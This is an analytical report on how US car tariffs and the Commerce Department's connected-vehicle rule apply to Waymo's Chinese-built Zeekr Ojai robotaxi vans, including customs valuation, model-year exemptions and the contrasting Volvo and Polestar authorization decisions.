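Customs officers classify goods in the condition in which they arrive. The American tariff schedule follows an international system, whose General Rule of Interpretation 2(a) puts an incomplete or unfinished article in the same category as the finished one if it already has the finished article's "essential character". The rule also covers goods that arrive in pieces, so a company cannot avoid the duty on cars by shipping a car as a kit.

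The rule is broad. Under the official notes to the international system, for example, a motor vehicle with no engine or no interior fittings still counts as a motor vehicle, and the Ojai's base vehicle has both.

The rule is hardly necessary here. The base vehicle is unfinished only as a robotaxi, and the tariff schedule has no separate category for robotaxis. It has a category for motor cars designed mainly to carry people, with a subdivision for those that run only on electricity. The van fits that description when it leaves the ship, so what Waymo later adds in Arizona does not change the duty.

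The tariff schedule lists car bodies separately. If Waymo imported bare body shells, as The Next Web's wording suggests, it would owe the duties on car bodies rather than the 100% tariff on electric cars. The claim is therefore wrong about either the van or the tariff.

Companies sometimes design goods to fit a lower-tariff category, which is called tariff engineering. Ford imported Transit Connect vans from Turkey with rear seats so that they would enter as passenger vehicles at 2.5% instead of as trucks at 25%, then removed the seats. An appeals court ruled against Ford in 2019, and Ford agreed in 2024 to pay $365 million to settle the government's claims. Waymo's case is different because Waymo adds equipment after import, and the van belongs to the same heavily taxed category before and after.

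Trump's car-tariff proclamation in the Federal Register rules out several other ways to reduce or recover the tariff. Importers can deduct the value of American parts only if the car qualifies under the trade agreement with Canada and Mexico, and a van from Ningbo cannot qualify. They also cannot reclaim the tariff by re-exporting the car, so Waymo would not get back the $9,500 if it moved an Ojai from America to a city such as London or Tokyo.

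A foreign-trade zone would not help much either. Companies can store or process imports in these US sites before paying duty, and factories there can sometimes choose the duty rate for the finished product over the rate for its parts. But under the proclamation, a car must keep the customs status it had when it entered the zone. Waymo could perhaps delay payment by storing vans in a zone, but it could not lower the rate by equipping them there. Waymo does not appear to have said whether it uses such a zone.

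### Whether the missing equipment lowers the bill

US customs value is normally the price the buyer actually pays for the goods when they are sold for export, excluding international shipping. If Zeekr leaves out a part and charges less as a result, the customs value falls by the same amount, which reduces the duty.

Leaving out Chinese connectivity equipment probably has little effect. Every $1,000 off the price saves $1,275 in duty, but a modem and its antennas cost far less than the $18,000 or more that would have to come off the price of a $38,000 van to reach The Next Web's range. The same article also gives about $38,000 as the reported cost of Zeekr's base vehicle. If that is the cost of the incomplete van, the price already reflects the missing equipment, which can't be deducted again. Declaring less than the price paid would be customs fraud, and there is no sign that anyone has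 accused Waymo or Zeekr of it.

Where Waymo's equipment is installed makes a much larger difference. If Waymo sent its sensors and computers to Ningbo for Zeekr to install, each vehicle's customs value would rise by $20,000 to $25,000, because American customs law includes the value of components that a buyer supplies free of charge to the foreign manufacturer. The extra duty would be between $25,500 and $31,875 per vehicle, before any allowance for American-made parts. Waymo keeps the equipment out of the vehicle's customs value by installing it in Arizona.

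This does save money, and in a loose sense Waymo avoids some tariffs, but the tariffs were probably not the reason for the arrangement. Waymo was also equipping I-Paces in America when the duty on a European car was only 2.5%. Doing the work in Arizona also keeps the self-driving system under Waymo's control, and the connected-vehicle rule is another strong reason not to do it in China.

The customs value of each van could also be higher than its price. If Waymo paid separately for design work in Gothenburg, some of that money might count toward the customs value, because the law can include engineering done outside the United States that was necessary to make the goods. The amount cannot be estimated because the terms of Waymo's contract with Zeekr are not public.

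### What Waymo did and said as the rates rose

Companies often hurry to import goods before a tariff starts. Waymo had more than four months to do this between the announcement of the 100% tariff in May 2024 and its introduction that September, but Zeekr was not yet producing the van in quantity. Most of the known imports arrived in 2026, when the rate was already far higher.

Waymo has said little publicly about how it would handle the duty and has not described a plan to avoid it. In August 2024, its spokesperson Ethan Teicher told The Verge, "We are monitoring the tariffs closely," according to Hawkins in *Waymo's Chinese-made robotaxis face new headwinds thanks to Biden's tariffs*. The company declined to tell Hawkins how many vans it had imported or whether the tariffs would change the number it planned to use.

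Later that month, Waymo's announcement of its sixth-generation system emphasised the lower cost but mentioned neither the tariffs nor Zeekr, as The Verge's *Waymo's new robotaxi will feature fewer sensors to help lower costs* (2024) pointed out. Waymo was evidently not eager to discuss the subject, but we can infer little from that about what it intended to pay.

### What the records cannot confirm

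No public document shows how much duty anyone has paid on these vans. The 127.5% that Forbes cites is the legal rate, and reports that Waymo "is paying" it are based on the assumption that the importer declared the vans as electric cars from China and paid accordingly. That assumption is unconfirmed but reasonable, because thousands of identical vans arriving at one of America's busiest ports would be difficult to pass off as something else.

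The details would be in the entry summary, the form on which an importer declares the category, value and origin of its goods and calculates the duty. Customs treats these forms as confidential. The bills of lading used to count the imports don't include this information.

Zeekr or another company may therefore be the importer, paying the duty and selling the vans to Waymo at a price that includes it. Waymo would then bear the cost indirectly, unless Zeekr had agreed to absorb part of it by charging less. Any refunds of the fentanyl duty would normally go to the importer.

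Government trade statistics offer a partial check on Forbes's account. Each month, the Census Bureau publishes the total value of electric cars imported from China and the duty calculated on them, but it combines all importers. A jump in the Los Angeles figures during 2026 would support the account, though it could not prove what Waymo paid for a particular van.

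## How the connected-vehicle rule applies to the Ojai

The connected-vehicle rule does not ban a car simply because a Chinese company built it. If Waymo's description of the base vehicle is accurate, the Ojai very probably complies, because Zeekr supplies neither the van's connectivity nor its self-driving software. The main doubts are about short-range radios and some of the software that Zeekr leaves in the van, and they matter only for vans from model year 2027 onward.

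### The making of the rule and Waymo's argument

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that wrote the rule, began in March 2024 by asking the public about six systems in modern cars, including battery management, driver assistance, connectivity and self-driving. Most commenters urged the agency to regulate less. The final rule, published with the agency's reasons in *Securing the Information and Communications Technology and Services Supply Chain* (2025), covers only two of the six, the vehicle connectivity system (VCS) and the automated driving system (ADS).

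The bureau published a proposed rule in the Federal Register on 26 September 2024 and accepted comments until 28 October. It received 101 comments, including one from Waymo. It published the final rule on 16 January 2025, and the rule took effect on 17 March.

According to WIRED's *Waymo finds way around US restrictions* (2025), Waymo argued in its comments that its vehicles should not be subject to the rule because American companies own and install all the connected technology on board. Waymo said it receives "base vehicles" from Geely without telematics, the equipment that sends data to and from a car. The Verge's *Waymo says its China-made, next-gen vehicle platform is still a go* (2025) quotes Waymo spokesperson Ethan Teicher, who said when the final rule came out that the company had filed comments "in support of the rule" and did not expect it to affect "our use of the Zeekr platform".

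Waymo can support the rule and still ask to fall outside it. The rule keeps Chinese-controlled robotaxi companies out of the American market, which benefits Waymo as long as it can keep buying Chinese vans.

The rule's legal basis is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. In February 2026 the Supreme Court held that the act does not authorise tariffs, but that decision probably does not threaten the rule. The act expressly lets a president "prevent, or prohibit" imports in which foreigners have a property interest, and the rule prohibits imports rather than taxing them. The rule was still in force in July 2026.

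### What the rule restricts

*ICTS Supply Chain* (2025), the binding text in the Code of Federal Regulations, defines a VCS as hardware or software that directly enables a car to send, receive or process radio signals above 450 megahertz. The definition covers mobile-phone links, Wi-Fi and Bluetooth, but excludes equipment that only senses the surroundings or only receives one-way signals, such as satellite navigation. VCS hardware means the system's programmable parts, including modems and the chips that control them, along with external antennas. It does not include brackets, fasteners or simple electronic parts.

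An ADS is hardware and software that together can perform the whole driving task on a sustained basis. The rule restricts only the software.

Covered software is software that runs on the main processor of a VCS or an ADS and directly enables it to work. It includes applications, operating systems and middleware, the software that connects the two. The definition excludes firmware, which is software written for a particular device, mainly to control it. It also excludes most open-source software and some older code. Covered software must involve a "foreign interest", such as a foreign company's ownership of the code or a continuing contract to maintain it, because the emergency powers law applies only to property in which a foreigner has an interest.

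Whether technology counts as Chinese depends on who designed, developed, manufactured or supplied it. A company is Chinese if it has its headquarters or main place of business in China, if it is incorporated under Chinese law, or if such a company controls it. Zeekr meets this definition, and so does its engineering centre in Gothenburg, so the van's design counts as Chinese even though it was done in Sweden. An engineer's Chinese citizenship does not, by itself, make software Chinese.

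Under the connected-vehicle rule, even one Chinese component makes a whole self-driving software suite count as Chinese unless an exclusion applies. Commenters asked the Bureau of Industry and Security to allow a small share of Chinese code, but the bureau refused because companies could add other code to dilute the Chinese part.

The rule contains several separate prohibitions, with different starting dates:

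| Who must comply | What the rule prohibits | When it starts |
|---|---|---|
| Importers of VCS hardware | Importing Chinese or Russian VCS hardware, separately or inside a vehicle | Model year 2030, or 1 January 2029 for hardware not tied to a model year |
| Connected vehicle manufacturers | Importing completed connected vehicles that contain Chinese or Russian covered software | Model year 2027 |
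| Connected vehicle manufacturers | Selling such vehicles in the United States | Model year 2027 |
| Manufacturers under Chinese or Russian control | Selling completed connected vehicles with any VCS hardware or covered software, whatever its origin | Model year 2027 |
| Manufacturers under Chinese or Russian control | Offering commercial services with completed connected vehicles that have an ADS | Model year 2027 |

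The import and sale prohibitions apply only to companies that act "knowingly", but the rule's definition of that term includes deliberately avoiding the facts. Waymo could not protect itself by declining to ask Zeekr what software is in the van, but it may rely on Zeekr's written statements and documents.

### Whether the base vehicle is a connected vehicle when it lands

The rule defines a connected vehicle as one built mainly for public roads that communicates wirelessly with "any other network or device". A Bluetooth link to one phone would be enough, even without an internet connection. Vehicles with a maximum loaded weight above 10,000 pounds (4,536 kg) are exempt, but the Ojai, a van for four passengers, is presumably well below that limit.

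If the base vehicle has no wireless equipment when it reaches Los Angeles, the import prohibitions do not apply to it, because it contains no VCS hardware and is not a completed connected vehicle.

A remote key could complicate this, because a van that exchanges radio signals with its key is arguably a connected vehicle. The definition has no exception for keys. That alone would have little effect on Waymo, because the prohibitions depend on whether the vehicle contains restricted hardware or software. Many car keys work at frequencies below 450 megahertz, too low to count as a VCS, and the rule excludes keys that use ultra-wideband, a newer short-range radio technology.

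A Bluetooth or Wi-Fi radio would matter more. If Zeekr left a Bluetooth radio in the dashboard, for example, the van would contain Chinese VCS hardware, which is lawful until model year 2030. It would probably also contain Chinese VCS software, which is unlawful in a finished Ojai from model year 2027. Waymo's statement about outside networks does not rule out such a radio.

The van is also unfinished when it arrives. The rule defines a completed connected vehicle as one that needs no further manufacturing "to perform its intended function", and this van's intended function is to carry passengers without a driver. Customs law uses a different test and treats the same van as a finished car. Waymo still could not import prohibited hardware in an unfinished van, because the hardware prohibition also covers parts already installed in an incomplete vehicle.

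### Why Waymo counts as the manufacturer

Under the rule, adding an automated driving system (ADS) to a connected vehicle is a manufacturing operation. Some commenters asked the Bureau of Industry and Security to exempt ADS software with no Chinese or Russian origin. Others asked it to exempt companies that hire a manufacturer to build vehicles with the company's own ADS for use in the company's own business. The bureau rejected both requests. The second request closely matches how Waymo operates, but the bureau did not identify the commenters.

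A connected vehicle manufacturer is an American person or company that does at least one of the following:

- makes or assembles completed connected vehicles in the United States for sale there
- imports completed connected vehicles for sale there
- adds ADS software to a completed connected vehicle for sale there

The bureau added the last category to the final rule to cover companies that buy finished cars and install their own self-driving systems. Waymo's work in Mesa fits that category if the van arrives complete, and the first category if it does not. Either way, Waymo is the manufacturer if running a robotaxi fleet counts as a sale. Zeekr builds most of the physical vehicle, but it is not an American company and does not turn the van into a robotaxi.

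This result favours Waymo, because the rule is much stricter for Chinese-controlled manufacturers. The bureau gives the example of a Chinese-controlled company that buys cars from an American firm, adds a self-driving system and offers rides through an app. That company would need special permission. Waymo, an American company, does the reverse by adding its system to a Chinese company's vans.

A supply contract with Zeekr should not change this. Under the rule, a contract gives a Chinese company control of another business only if it lets the company decide important matters for that business. Nothing known about the arrangement suggests that Zeekr has such power over Waymo.

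Public records do not show who imports the vans, and the importer's identity could matter. If an American subsidiary of Zeekr imported completed connected vehicles and sold them to Waymo, it would be a Chinese-controlled manufacturer. From model year 2027, it could not sell Waymo a van that already had a working connectivity system, even if every part of that system were American. It could sell an unconnected base vehicle, so Zeekr may need the van to leave China without connectivity as much as Waymo does.

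### Why the work has to happen in Arizona

WIRED's headline suggests that Waymo found a way around the restrictions. In one respect, the Bureau of Industry and Security anticipated Waymo's business model, since it expected companies to buy "otherwise completed (and compliant)" cars and add their own self-driving systems. But the bureau's example of such a purchase involves cars from an American manufacturer.

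The bureau was stricter about Chinese factories. It wrote that the rule would prohibit the sale of completed connected vehicles made by a Chinese-controlled manufacturer, even one working for an American company. It reasoned that a factory that installs VCS hardware or covered software also "supplies" it, regardless of who designed it. Whether this prohibition covers the Ojai therefore seems to depend on whether its Chinese factory installs either.

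In another of the bureau's examples, a Chinese contract manufacturer assembles cars outside China for an American company and installs their connectivity equipment and software. The bureau treats that equipment and software as Chinese-supplied and the import as prohibited, because the manufacturer's nationality matters as well as the factory's location.

Waymo therefore cannot safely send its own computers and modems to Ningbo for Zeekr to install, even if it designed all of them in California. Under the rule, Zeekr's work would make them Chinese-supplied technology. The same would apply if Zeekr installed them at a plant in another country. Waymo avoids this problem by installing them in Mesa with Magna, a Canadian company.

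Waymo's legal position is therefore that Zeekr does not supply the restricted systems because it never installs them. That argument would fail for any van in which Zeekr installed one.

Waymo didn't need to argue that its vehicles should not be subject to the rule. The Ojai is plainly a completed connected vehicle once Waymo has added a modem and the Waymo Driver, and the better argument is that the rule covers the Ojai and the Ojai complies. The restricted systems don't have to be American, though Waymo's comments might imply that they do. A modem from South Korea or Germany would also be lawful if no Chinese or Russian company had a part in designing, making or supplying it.

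### Whether a robotaxi fleet counts as a sale

Waymo keeps its vans and charges passengers for rides. The rule defines a sale as distributing a new completed connected vehicle "for purchase, lease, or other commercial operations" for a price. In ordinary English, a company that equips a van and then runs it has not distributed it to anyone, and no one has paid a price for it.

On that reading, Waymo does not sell any vehicles. It might not be a connected vehicle manufacturer either, because every category in the definition of that term involves vehicles "for sale". The prohibition on selling cars with Chinese covered software would then not apply to its fleet.

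The Bureau of Industry and Security seems to have intended a broader meaning. It says it included "other commercial operations" in the proposed definition to stop Chinese-controlled companies from putting self-driving systems into finished cars and running them as robotaxis. In the final rule, it explicitly banned manufacturers under Chinese or Russian control from offering such services, and it presented this addition as a clarification.

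Lawyers could use that addition to support either side. If operating robotaxis already counted as a sale, the new wording only clarified the rule, which also covers Waymo's fleet. If it did not, the addition extended the rule to robotaxi operation by Chinese-controlled companies but not by American ones. The bureau's explanation favours the broader reading, while the ordinary meaning of "distributing" and "for a price" favours the narrower one.

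Waymo's public argument does not rely on the narrower reading. Relying on it would be risky because wilful violations can bring a fine of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. Waymo would also lose the argument for that reading if it transferred vans to another fleet operator for a price, because that would be much closer to an ordinary sale.

Even if Waymo counts as a seller, it may still operate Ojais that contain no Chinese covered software. The definition of a sale therefore matters only if some of Zeekr's software falls within the rule.

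### The Zeekr software that remains

The software that manages the battery is almost certainly outside the rule. Battery management was one of six systems the Bureau of Industry and Security first considered, but commenters pointed out that battery management systems normally have no wireless link of their own. The bureau dropped battery management from the rule and later refused requests to put it back. If a battery system had its own cellular modem, however, the bureau could treat that modem as a vehicle connectivity system (VCS).

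Brakes and steering are harder to classify because the Waymo Driver cannot drive without them. The bureau counts actuators, which turn electronic commands into movement, among the hardware of self-driving systems. One could therefore argue that the software inside a brake controller "directly enables" the Waymo Driver.

The rule probably does not cover software embedded in a brake controller, for two reasons. First, covered software must run on the system's primary processing unit, which the bureau describes as the central or graphics computer that runs the system's applications and operating system. For the Waymo Driver, that is Waymo's own computer. Second, a brake controller's embedded software would usually be firmware, which the rule excludes. In a similar example, the bureau classifies as firmware the software embedded in a foreign-made chip that handles messages on a car's internal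 data network.

The bureau concedes that there is no "bright line" between applications, middleware and firmware. In the Ojai, the hardest software to classify would be any Zeekr program that receives commands from the Waymo Driver, checks them and passes them to the brakes or steering. Such a program is probably outside the rule if it runs on a small separate controller, but it could well be covered if it shares a processor with the self-driving system. No public information shows whether such a program exists or, if it does, where it runs.

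The rule would allow a passenger screen that only displays information from Waymo's computer. But if Zeekr supplied a screen with its own Wi-Fi or Bluetooth, the rule could cover the software running that connection.

The rule also excludes software components from before 17 March 2026, as long as no company under a foreign adversary's control maintains or changes them after that date. Zeekr had been mass-producing the van for more than a year by then, so much of its software could qualify. A component would lose this exclusion if Zeekr later updated it. If a covered program needed a safety fix like the one in the 2025 software recall, Waymo might have to find a supplier outside China to write it. Zeekr could still update the battery or brake firmware, because the rule does not cover firmware.

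The rule also permits Chinese sensors. Several commenters wanted the bureau to ban Chinese lidar, and it agreed that lidar might pose a security risk. But it focused on the software that controls the car and the systems that send data out of it, and left open a later rule on sensors. The sensors Gizmodo listed among the van's missing parts would therefore not have broken this rule.

### What applied in May 2026 and what changes with model year 2027

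The rule had been in force for more than a year when Waymo announced public rides in the Ojai in May 2026, but it exempts older model years. The *Exemptions* section of the Code of Federal Regulations allows imports of Chinese vehicle connectivity system hardware in vehicles from model years before 2030. Vehicles from model years before 2027 are exempt from the software prohibitions and from the restrictions on Chinese-controlled manufacturers.

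An Ojai of model year 2026 or earlier could therefore have arrived with a Chinese modem and Chinese connectivity software without breaking this rule. Leaving the equipment out of those vans was a choice, and may have been a sensible one, since Waymo would otherwise have had to redesign the van for model year 2027 and explain the Chinese equipment to its critics in the meantime. Articles that present the disconnected van as the only way Waymo could launch in 2026 misstate what the law required at the time.

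A manufacturer assigns each version of a vehicle a model year, which need not match the year of production. By American convention, a 2027 model can enter production as early as January 2026, so some vans built in 2026 may belong to model year 2027. The tenth character of each van's vehicle identification number indicates its model year.

The rule defines a model year as covering at most 24 months of production, so Zeekr could not call its vans 2026 models indefinitely. The second version of the Ojai would be a natural point to change the model year, though its new seats and trim do not by themselves require a change.

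If Zeekr built one of the vans waiting in Mesa as a 2026 model and Waymo adds the Waymo Driver in 2027, the van probably keeps its 2026 model year, because the rule's definition of model year disregards the calendar year of production. If so, Waymo can equip its older vans at any time without losing the exemption. One could argue instead that Waymo has manufactured a 2027 vehicle, since adding the Driver is a manufacturing operation.

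From model year 2027, the Ojai cannot contain Chinese covered software, apart from older code that meets the exclusion. Waymo says the van already meets this requirement, so it should have little practical effect. From model year 2030, VCS hardware must also be free of Chinese parts that contribute to its communication function. That could take more work, because the origin of Waymo's modems is not public, and a single Chinese microcontroller can make an otherwise foreign unit unlawful to import. Waymo can still import Chinese VCS hardware to repair vehicles from model years before 2030.

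### The supposed exemption for contracts signed before 2030

The rule does not exempt contracts signed before 2030, although some press coverage has claimed that it does. Such an exemption would let Waymo sign a long contract with Zeekr in 2029 and receive otherwise prohibited vehicles for years afterwards.

The exemptions to the connected-vehicle rule in the Code of Federal Regulations all depend on the vehicle's model year or the date the hardware is imported, not on the date of a contract. A model year 2027 Ojai must therefore meet the software requirements, regardless of when Waymo's partnership with Zeekr began.

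The claim that the rule exempts deals made before 2030 probably comes from a misunderstanding of the hardware dates. Companies may import Chinese VCS hardware for vehicles of model years before 2030, and a reporter could easily mistake this for an exemption based on the date of the deal. The claim also leaves out the software prohibitions, which begin three model years earlier, in model year 2027.

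The closest thing to an exemption for existing arrangements is temporary permission. Carmakers told the Bureau of Industry and Security that they often redesign a vehicle's technology only every four to six years, so the deadlines could fall mid-cycle. The bureau replied that it would consider temporary permission for a manufacturer that could show it would comply by the next redesign. The manufacturer would have to apply, and an old contract would not guarantee approval.

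### How a company shows that it complies

Companies normally show compliance by filing a declaration of conformity, a signed statement to the Bureau of Industry and Security that the covered software or vehicle connectivity system hardware does not come from a Chinese or Russian company. A connected vehicle manufacturer must file the declaration at least 60 days before the first import or sale of each model year. If nothing important has changed, the manufacturer can confirm the previous year's declaration instead of preparing a new one.

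The declaration must also certify that the company has investigated its suppliers and that it or a third party holds the supporting documents. The bureau originally wanted companies to submit full lists of their software and hardware components, but dropped the plan after companies objected to the cost and the risk to trade secrets. Companies must keep their records for ten years and provide them on request, and knowingly making a false statement is a crime.

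Waymo may not need to file a declaration for software that it wrote itself, because the rule covers only software that involves a foreign interest. Waymo's foreign shareholders, such as Temasek and Mubadala, would not create a filing duty merely by owning shares without control. But Waymo could have to file if a foreign supplier kept rights in the modem's software or a duty to maintain it. This would apply even to a supplier from an allied country, because the bureau refused to exempt allies.

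A company needs an authorization to do something the rule prohibits. General authorizations allow whole classes of low-risk transactions, but companies under Chinese or Russian control cannot use them. In the proposed rule, these classes included manufacturers of fewer than 1,000 vehicles and vehicles used only for testing. A commercial fleet the size of Waymo's would not have qualified under either. The final rule leaves the bureau to announce the classes separately.

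A specific authorization covers a particular transaction. According to the Code of Federal Regulations, the bureau examines the risk that someone could take data from the vehicle or control it remotely, and may attach conditions such as outside audits. The bureau normally decides within 90 days, and an applicant must wait for the decision before going ahead. If Waymo discovered that a 2027 Ojai contained Chinese covered software, it would have 30 days to stop the prohibited conduct and apply for an authorization. Waymo could appeal a refusal to the department's Under Secretary for Industry and Security.

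An advisory opinion would be more useful to Waymo if the company believes the Ojai already complies but wants certainty about, say, the software that links the Waymo Driver to the brakes. Waymo would describe the actual transaction and the technology involved, and the bureau would aim to answer within 60 days, though it can decline to answer. Waymo could rely on the answer as long as the facts it gave were complete and remained true.

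Teicher's January 2025 statement gave only Waymo's reading of the rule. The company could not yet have had an advisory opinion, because the bureau accepted requests only after the rule took effect that March. The department may have examined the Ojai since then without the public knowing, because it does not publish its decisions on specific authorizations and can choose whether to publish an advisory opinion. The absence of a published ruling would therefore not show that Waymo never asked for one, or that the department agreed with the company's reading.

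## What the Commerce Department decided on Polestar and Volvo

In 2026 the Commerce Department allowed Volvo Cars to keep selling connected cars in the United States but refused the same permission to Polestar, a smaller Swedish electric-car brand that Volvo co-founded. Geely Holding, the group behind Zeekr, owns a majority of both companies. The two decisions are the best available evidence of how the department treats carmakers under Chinese control, although neither concerned the Ojai. The department keeps such decisions confidential, so nearly everything known about these two comes from Volvo and Polestar.

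### Why ownership alone can bar a car

Volvo and Polestar needed permission because, from model year 2027, the connected-vehicle rule bars Chinese-controlled manufacturers from selling connected cars in the United States, wherever the technology inside them comes from. Polestar warned in 2024 that the rule would "effectively prohibit" it from selling cars in the country, including cars made there, according to Mannes and Shepardson's *US cranks up pressure on China EVs with Polestar ban*.

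While the department was drafting the rule, some commenters asked whether ownership would matter if a company designed and built its cars outside China. The Bureau of Industry and Security answered that Chinese control of the manufacturer was an "unacceptable risk" wherever the work took place, because China could compel the company to provide access to its cars' connectivity or self-driving systems. By that reasoning, moving production to South Carolina would not remove the risk.

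In one of the bureau's examples, a Chinese company's subsidiary builds cars in the United States with connectivity equipment and software from an unrelated, non-Chinese supplier. The subsidiary may not sell those cars without a specific authorization. In another, a Chinese-controlled importer brings in cars that contain no Chinese connectivity technology. It may import them once it has filed a declaration, but it may not sell them to a dealer, because it has "direct privileged access" to their systems before the sale and the bureau regards the sale itself as supplying the technology.

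Several commenters wanted a fixed ownership threshold, such as 50% or 25%. The bureau refused, because a company could adjust its shareholdings to fall below the threshold while its Chinese owner stayed in charge. The test under the rule is instead whether a Chinese owner has the power to decide important matters for the company, even if the owner never uses that power. Geely's majority stakes would have put Volvo and Polestar over either threshold.

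The bureau also rejected a proposal to judge cars by where their technology was designed instead of by who owned the maker. Chinese-controlled carmakers therefore remain subject to the prohibition wherever they do their design work, but the bureau said that the location of that work, the company's structure and its security practices would all be important when it considered authorizing an exception.

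### What Volvo received

Volvo Cars announced its authorization on 26 May 2026. Reuters' *Volvo Cars wins US approval to keep importing vehicles with 'connected car'* quotes the company as saying it had to apply "given our ownership". In its own statement, Volvo said the decision followed "constructive discussions" with American officials about its governance, technology and data security.

Bloomberg's *Volvo Car Avoids US Ban on Connected Vehicles Tied to China* (2026) describes the outcome as an agreement with the Trump administration. That suggests Volvo accepted some conditions, as the rule allows, but neither side has published any.

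The authorization is probably narrower than the headlines imply. Mannes and Shepardson report that Volvo said it must still meet the rule's specifications across its American range. The company therefore seems to be allowed to sell cars despite its Chinese ownership, but not to put Chinese covered software in them. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, an authorization normally lasts at least one model year, and the bureau can change or withdraw it at any time.

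Debbie Dingell, a Democratic member of Congress from Michigan, objected within a week. In a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, she argued that Chinese influence over a carmaker could not be dealt with "simply through corporate restructuring, branding distinctions, or supply chain adjustments" (Office of Debbie Dingell, 2026). She asked what criteria the department had used, what safeguards it had imposed and whether it expected to approve similar companies, which suggests that the department had not made the terms public.

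### Why Polestar expected the same answer

Perez reports in *Polestar Wants Answers After Being Banned In The US* that Polestar applied in May 2025. The bureau took about 13 months to decide, instead of its normal 90 days. Polestar says officials told its outside lawyers in January 2026 that they had enough information and were preparing to recommend approval.

Again by Polestar's account, Jeffrey Kessler, the Under Secretary who heads the bureau, told the company's managers in April that they could reasonably expect approval if Volvo received it. Volvo received approval in May, but the department turned Polestar down on 24 June.

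This history comes from a letter that Peter Wexler, a Polestar executive in the United States, sent to the company's American dealers on 18 August. The Wall Street Journal reviewed the letter, and CBT News' *Polestar says it was blindsided before U.S. ban, WSJ reports* summarises the Journal's report. The department did not respond to the Journal, so there is no official account to check the letter against. Polestar also had reason to stress how unexpected the refusal was, because its dealers were demanding an explanation and one was suing it for at least $25 million over an investment in a showroom.

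Wexler's claim of unequal treatment rests on a comparison of the Polestar 3 and the Volvo EX90. Volvo builds both on the same production line in Ridgeville, South Carolina. They have nearly identical hardware and, Wexler wrote, the same software. If so, the technology in the cars cannot explain why one must leave the market and the other can stay. Polestar told the department that the difference in treatment was "contrary to law". American courts generally expect an agency to treat similar cases alike or explain why it has not, though they give the government more latitude on national security.

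The comparison leaves out Polestar's other US model, the Polestar 4, which is built in South Korea. Polestar moved production there in 2025, partly to avoid US tariffs on Chinese-made electric cars. An authorization covers particular transactions, so the department could perhaps have approved the Polestar 3 and refused the Polestar 4. It approved neither, which suggests that it objected to the company rather than to one model, but this is weak evidence without the text of the application.

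Polestar says it repeatedly offered to discuss safeguards. Jalopnik's *'Contrary To Law' Polestar Still Doesn't Understand Why It's Banned From Selling* quotes the Journal's list of them: limits on where data is stored and who can see it, auditing and reporting requirements, and independent cybersecurity assessments. These closely resemble the measures the Bureau of Industry and Security had said might make a risky transaction acceptable. The bureau also listed controls on corporate governance. Press accounts of Polestar's offer do not mention such controls, but Volvo put them first when it described its own talks.

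Volvo may therefore have agreed to limit Geely's influence over its management in a way that Polestar did not, though this is a guess based on a press statement and summaries of a letter. Another possible explanation is that Polestar has repeatedly needed money from Geely and its chairman, Li Shufu, which could make it look more dependent on its Chinese owner. Perez points out that the two companies may also handle software differently. The department received Dingell's complaint about Volvo roughly three weeks before it refused Polestar, but nothing published shows that the complaint influenced the decision.

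### Why Polestar never got an explanation

Polestar chose not to appeal because, after discussions with officials, it believed an appeal would probably fail. Reynolds (2026), in *Surprisingly Polestar Won't Fight Leaving The U.S*, adds that the company would not go to court either. Polestar sold fewer than 6,000 cars in the US in 2025, about 6% of its worldwide total.

Polestar's decision not to appeal made it harder for the company to learn why it had lost. The Code of Federal Regulations requires the bureau to notify an applicant of its decision in writing, but expressly requires reasons only for decisions on appeals. Polestar had 45 days to appeal, so the deadline was 8 August if the written notice was dated 24 June. On 18 August, Wexler told dealers that Polestar was still trying to find out why it had been refused.

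The Commerce Department declined to exempt Polestar from the rule, which already barred the company from selling connected cars starting with model year 2027. Most headlines called this a "ban", but the department did not issue an order against Polestar. The company can still sell its existing stock and provide repairs and software updates for cars already on the road.

The refusal does not close the production line in South Carolina, because the rule restricts sales in the United States, not manufacturing. The factory could in principle keep building Polestar 3s for sale in Europe. Volvo had planned to build all Polestar 3s there instead of also building some in Chengdu, China, but said in June that it was too early to tell whether the refusal would change that plan.

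### Three arrangements compared

Waymo buys vehicles from a Geely company, but Geely does not own Waymo. The table compares Waymo's arrangement with those of Polestar and Volvo. Neither company sells cars with an automated driving system (ADS) in the United States, so only connectivity software matters for them.

| Arrangement | Owner | Place of assembly | Source of connectivity and self-driving software | Treatment under the rule |
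|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polestar selling its own cars | Geely Holding (majority) | South Carolina (Polestar 3) and South Korea (Polestar 4) | Polestar 3 shares Volvo's software, by Polestar's account; no ADS | Cannot sell from model year 2027; department refused an authorization |
| Volvo selling under its permission | Geely Holding (majority) | Mostly Europe; South Carolina for the EX90 | Volvo and its suppliers, who must still meet the rule's limits on Chinese software; no ADS | Can sell under a specific authorization with unpublished terms |
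| Waymo completing a Zeekr base vehicle | Alphabet (majority); Geely owns Zeekr, the supplier | Ningbo, then Mesa, Arizona | Waymo, by its own account | Waymo says it complies; no authorization is publicly known |

A company might need an authorization even if it isn't Chinese-owned. Mannes and Shepardson report that Ford and other carmakers were also seeking permission for models that had been on sale in the United States for years. Ford is an American company, so it must need permission because of where some of its technology comes from or who installs it. Waymo is in some ways more like Ford than like Polestar, because it is also an American company that relies partly on Chinese manufacturing.

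### Whether the results are inconsistent

In *Washington blocked Polestar. So why are Chinese-built robotaxis on American streets?*, Fix (2026) asks regulators to explain why they treat Polestar and Waymo differently. Polestar cannot sell a 2027 car assembled in South Carolina, while Waymo carries passengers in vans that Geely engineers designed and a Geely factory in China built. If Geely's involvement makes the South Carolina car too dangerous, it seems odd to accept the van.

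Timing explains part of the apparent inconsistency. Ojais from model year 2026 or earlier and the Polestars still on sale are all exempt from the software and ownership prohibitions, so the fair comparison is between a 2027 Polestar and a 2027 Ojai.

For those vehicles, the reply is that Waymo, not Zeekr, is the manufacturer of the finished robotaxi. The ownership prohibition applies to the company that sells or operates the connected car, because that company can access the car's systems. Polestar controls its cars' software and updates it after sale. Waymo says the connected systems in the Ojai belong to Waymo, not Zeekr. To be in Zeekr's position, Polestar would have to deliver unconnected cars to an American company, which would then install its own modem and software.

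This reply explains well how the rule works and answers the charge that the department is applying it inconsistently, but it doesn't show that the rule restricts the right things. Someone who thinks a Chinese-built body and its remaining electronics are dangerous in themselves will find the distinction unconvincing, and the bill before Congress would largely eliminate that distinction.

The reply also depends on facts that only Waymo and Zeekr can confirm. The question in the summary of Fix's article, "who is checking?", is better than the one in its headline. Waymo may not have to file a declaration of conformity, and the bureau does not appear to have announced any inspection of a base vehicle.

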